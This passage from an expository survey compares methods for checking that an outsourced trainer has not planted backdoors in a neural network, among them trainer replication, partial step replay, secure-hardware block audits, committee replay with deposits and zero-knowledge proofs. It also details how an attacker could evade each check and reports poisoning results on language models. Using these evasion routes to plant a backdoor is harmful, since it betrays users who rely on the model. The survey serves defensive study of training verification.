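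The method assumes that malicious trainers do not collude, because models with a shared backdoor could resemble each other and form their own tight cluster. The user also needs about six honest trainers to classify more than 95 per cent correctly, however many she hires, so at most two of eight trainers can be malicious, or ten of 16. A different test worked with only five trainers, but Jia and colleagues concede that they chose its cut-off to suit their results.

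Replication is expensive too. If tampering with a single step is enough for the attacker, and $T$ is the total number of steps, then

$$\Pr[\text{the user replicates that step}]=\frac{mk}{T},\qquad \text{extra steps}=mk(n-1)$$

One of their training runs had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps each. If one step had been tampered with, a user who had seven additional trainers replicate the same nine stretches would have a 20 per cent chance of including that step. She would pay for 126,000 extra steps, 1.4 times as many as in the original training.

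A well-informed attacker may also be able to stay within the cluster. Jia and colleagues tried this with two kinds of backdoor and failed, even when the attacker knew the reference images. Su and colleagues then attacked their own version of the test, with one malicious trainer and six honest ones, and changed 64 per cent of the answers they targeted. Their version reproduced only the rule for accepting a model, and they used a language model, while most of the original experiments used image classifiers.

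### Repeating one step on the last layers

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, save computation by repeating only part of a step. Their method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, involves one trainer and one auditor, who could be the user. After a training step, the trainer hands over the new parameters and the exact recipe, including the batch of examples. The auditor starts from the same old parameters, freezes the early layers, and repeats the step for the last layers only. She accepts the step if

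$$\big\|W_{trainer}-W_{auditor}\big\|_2<\varepsilon$$

where both lists contain the new parameters of the layers she retrained. To choose $\varepsilon$, she repeats honest steps and observes how much the results vary.

Gradient calculation starts at the output and works backwards, so the auditor can stop after a few layers. For one of the models, checking a training step took about a third as long as performing it.

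Seddik and colleagues tested four language models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. When the auditor checked only the last layer, poisoning 10 per cent of a batch clearly increased the distance for three of the models. For the fourth, Llama 3.2, the distance increased only when half the batch was poisoned. This gap is serious because Llama was also the easiest model to attack, and 10 per cent poisoning was enough to make it refuse 56 per cent of triggered requests. Checking a few more layers made smaller amounts of poisoning visible. The results are ratios of distances, so they do not show how often an auditor using a particular $\varepsilon$ would miss an attack or accuse an honest trainer.

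The definition also lets the trainer evade the check. The correct new values of the last layers depend on the old parameters and the batch, not on how he changes the earlier layers during the same step, so he could update the last layers honestly and alter the others, which the auditor does not compare. She could prevent this by choosing which layers to check after he has committed to the new values of all of them, but repeating the step for an early layer takes nearly as much computation as repeating the whole step.

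The method also requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware, and detection gets worse if the auditor repeats several training steps at a time. It is poorly suited to low-rank adaptation, which does not adjust the layers she would check.

### Recomputing sampled blocks in secure hardware

Neither of these methods helps a user who never receives the parameters. AFTUNE, a system Jin and colleagues propose for proprietary models, lets her audit the training without them.

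The trainer divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few consecutive layers over a few consecutive steps. He records the parameters at the start and end of each block and what passes between neighbouring blocks, then sends the user hashes of these records. After training, the user names the blocks she wants to check. A trusted execution environment on the trainer's side loads each one, confirms that the records match the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results. Each block fits into the environment's protected memory, which is too small for a whole large language model. The user learns only whether the block passed.

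Jin and colleagues used blocks of four layers and eight steps for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Keeping the records increased the time to train on 2,048 examples by 21 per cent, from 62.8 to 76.1 seconds, and used 146 gigabytes of storage. Checking one block took 48 seconds, so checking all 128 blocks in the run would take about 1.7 hours of secure computation, compared with little more than a minute of training. The trainer can spread this work over many ordinary processors, but most users would probably check only a sample.

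### How many blocks to check

Suppose the trainer has tampered with a share $f$ of the blocks, and the user checks $s$ blocks, choosing each one independently at random. Each check misses the tampering with probability $1-f$, so she finds it with probability

$$1-(1-f)^s$$

If 1 per cent of the blocks are bad and the user checks 300, her chance of catching at least one bad block is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent. As long as the share of bad blocks stays the same, she needs 300 checks whether the run has 10,000 blocks or ten million.

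In practice she would not check the same block twice, which improves her chances slightly. The table gives the probability of finding the tampering, in per cent, for a run of 1,000 blocks.

| Bad blocks | 10 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 65 | 97 |
| 100 | 65 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

If all the tampering fits into a single block, the chance of finding it equals the share of blocks the user checks. To be 95 per cent sure of finding it, she would have to check 95 per cent of the run. If the run had a million blocks, 300 checks would find the tampered block only 0.03 per cent of the time.

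An attacker who knows how the trainer's records divide the run into blocks will try to change as few of them as possible. Jin and colleagues calculate that he can change 10 per cent of Llama's parameters within one four-layer block, so a user who checks half of all blocks has a 50 per cent chance of catching him. With two-layer blocks, he must change at least two, and her chance rises to 75 per cent. But smaller blocks require more records and slow training further.

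The user is more likely to catch tampering if she knows where it has to occur. Poisoned examples, for instance, must enter through the blocks that contain the first layers. If the trainer poisons 10 per cent of the examples and packs them into as few blocks as possible, she has a 36 per cent chance of catching him by checking a fifth of all blocks at random. Her chance rises to 98 per cent if she checks half as many but picks them all from the 16 blocks that take in the data. She should start checking only after he has committed to the whole record, because a trainer who notices where she looks can tamper elsewhere.

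A trainer who tampers with a single block will often prefer a late one, since further training may weaken a backdoor. In the scheme by Jia and colleagues, the main trainer does not know how many stretches there will be, so he cannot easily save the attack for the end. If a trainer knows the length of the run, the user can always include the last few steps in her sample.

### Replay by a committee, with a deposit at stake

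Su and colleagues accept that an audit will miss some tampering and try to make tampering unprofitable. In OVIG, the trainer saves the state of the model at fixed intervals, for example every 2,000 steps. After training, he commits to all the saved states on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can easily alter. A random number that becomes available only afterwards determines which 5 per cent of the intervals are checked. Committee members replay each of these intervals from its saved starting state and compare the result with its saved end state. If any interval fails, the trainer loses his payment and some or all of a deposit. The scheme assumes that most of the committee is honest.

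The committee compares gradients instead of parameters at the two end points, because some common update rules shrink the traces that tampering leaves in the parameters. Su and colleagues estimate that a committee of five would add 14.3 per cent to the computation for a run of a million steps that adjusts 25 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model. The estimate excludes the work of setting the tolerance beforehand.

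The check caught every case of four kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision and altering the inputs. The reported attack success rate of 0 per cent applies only to intervals that the committee replays. If the trainer tampers with one interval out of 500 and the committee replays 25, the committee misses the altered interval 95 per cent of the time.

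The deposit has to make up for this. Let $p$ be the probability that the audit catches a cheating trainer, and $\eta$ the probability that an honest trainer fails it. $R$ is the payment for the job, $C$ is what the trainer saves by cheating, and $V$ is what a successful backdoor is worth to him. Honest work pays better if the amount $L$ that he stands to lose from his deposit satisfies

$$L>\frac{C+(1-p)V}{p-\eta}-R$$

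Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about 493 dollars for their example. If a backdoor were worth a million dollars to the trainer and he could insert it in a single interval, the deposit would have to exceed 21 million dollars, with $p=0.05$ and $\eta=0.005$ and leaving out $C$ and $R$. The scheme is therefore better at deterring a trainer who wants to save on computation than one who wants to use a backdoor to sell loan approvals.

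### A tolerance in place of a threshold

Even when the trainer is honest, replaying the training rarely reproduces the record exactly. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 plus 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies grow over many training steps.

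The user therefore has to decide how large a difference $D$ she will accept. This tolerance, $\tau$, has much the same role as the acceptance threshold $a^*$, and it can cause two kinds of error:

$$\text{false alarm: }\Pr[D>\tau\mid\text{honest}]\qquad\text{miss: }\Pr[D\le\tau\mid\text{tampered}]$$

Raising $\tau$ reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely.

Su and colleagues set the tolerance by running honest training on several types of processor and recording how far the gradients differed. They tripled this tolerance for real audits, though even the original rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. When they reused a tripled tolerance from one data set on another, it rejected up to 1.1 per cent of honest intervals. At that rate, if errors are independent, an honest trainer would fail an audit of 25 intervals about 24 per cent of the time. Their deposit calculation assumes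 a false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent for the whole job, so users would be wise to set a new tolerance for each data set.

If the check tolerates too large a difference, an attacker can hide malicious changes within it. Su and colleagues attacked an older check, which compares parameters by one overall distance, with changes just small enough to pass. On a language model, the attack failed when the user replayed single steps, but it changed every targeted answer when she replayed intervals of 2,000 steps. Differences that arise even in honest training grow with the length of the replay, so the tolerance has to grow too. On an image network, the attack changed 60 per cent of the targeted answers even when the user replayed single steps. None of these attacks succeeded against Su and colleagues' own check, which compares gradients. This is encouraging, but they designed both the check and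 the attack, and the attack aimed to change particular answers rather than plant a backdoor with a trigger.

How well a tolerance works depends on numerical precision. AFTUNE can also check a finished model's answers, but Jin and colleagues found a common 16-bit format too coarse for this. Rounding errors in honest runs were often about as large as the changes an attacker needed, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. For checks of training, the 16-bit format was adequate against the attacks they tried, which required much larger changes to the parameters.

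Another option is to make the replay reproduce the original rounding. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes such a method, in which an honest replay matches exactly and any difference is evidence of cheating. But the trainer has to record how he rounded. Su and colleagues estimate that exact replay adds 4.75 times as much computation as their own method and needs more than 1,000 times the storage.

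### Proofs that need no replay

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer proves that the delivered model results from running the agreed algorithm on data he has committed to, with a given random seed. The user can check the proof quickly without seeing the data or the parameters, and nobody has to replay the training. A false claim passes only with negligible probability. Because the proof covers every step, tampering with a single step is no harder to catch than tampering with many. But Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the trainer's work on the proof grows in proportion to the number of steps.

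In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step of training a large language model. They cite a figure of about 15 minutes of proving per training step for an image network.

Low-rank adaptation is more manageable because it changes only a small set of added parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents proofs that cover every part of such a training step. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step took 16.8 seconds on average, and 31.2 seconds with about twice as many added parameters. At 16.8 seconds per step, the proofs for 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours if the trainer computed them one after another. The user could check the final proof on a laptop in under 0.2 seconds.

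Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving only a finished model's loss on test texts. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the texts, and the trainer proves the loss. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This could help a user who can reach her model only through the trainer's servers, since it ties the score to one fixed model. But it again checks the result instead of the training process, so it will miss a backdoor that the test texts do not activate.

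### Faithful training with tampered random numbers

Even a complete proof of training does not rule out the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in a network's random weights. A replay from those weights will reproduce the trainer's model, and a proof that he computed everything else correctly will be valid.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The user can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that he sampled them properly, or several parties can generate them together.

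The first remedy is the simplest when there is one user. She can send a short seed from which a standard generator produces all the random numbers, much as the user does in OVIG. She should pick the seed herself, because a trainer who picks it can try many seeds and keep the one that suits him best, even though he probably cannot create whatever pattern he likes. In Proof-of-Training-Steps, the seed is part of the recipe that the trainer reports, so the auditor would have to insist on choosing it.

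Proof of proper sampling leaves the choice of seed with the trainer but requires another proof. Joint generation is useful when many people will rely on the model and none wants to trust a seed that somebody else picked. Each party first commits to a secret number. Once everyone has committed, they reveal their numbers, and the sum, reduced to a fixed range, becomes the seed. If at least one party chose at random, the seed is random, because nobody could adjust a number after seeing the others. A party who dislikes the outcome might refuse to reveal, so the participants also need a rule for that case.

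A similar problem can arise with the base model, the one that fine-tuning starts from. In AFTUNE, the trainer publishes a hash of the base model, and the user can confirm that fine-tuning began with that model, but she has to trust that it was clean. A backdoor already in the base model could survive faithful fine-tuning.

### Missing procedures and poisoned data

A user who is buying expertise has a more basic problem, because she has no procedure of her own to check the trainer's work against. The trainer could commit to a written procedure before he starts, and she could then confirm that he followed it in full. But he might have built the backdoor into the procedure, for example by including poisoned examples in the data he supplied. An independent expert could review the plan, and would find a few pages of settings easier to read than millions of parameters. However, the training data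 may be too large to read, and a trainer who sells his expertise may not want to reveal it. PAC verification does not require a procedure, but it can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

A user who specifies the whole training process still depends on the quality of her own data. If an outsider has added poisoned examples to her training set, an honest trainer who follows her instructions will produce a backdoored model. The hashes will be correct, every replay will match the record, and several independent trainers will return similar models.

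In experiments by Seddik and colleagues, the four models learned to refuse between 69 and 88 per cent of triggered requests when a quarter of each batch was poisoned. The auditor could notice such batches only because the trainer claimed to have used clean ones. If the poisoned examples had been in the user's own data, the trainer and auditor would have computed the same update, and the distance between their results would have been close to zero.
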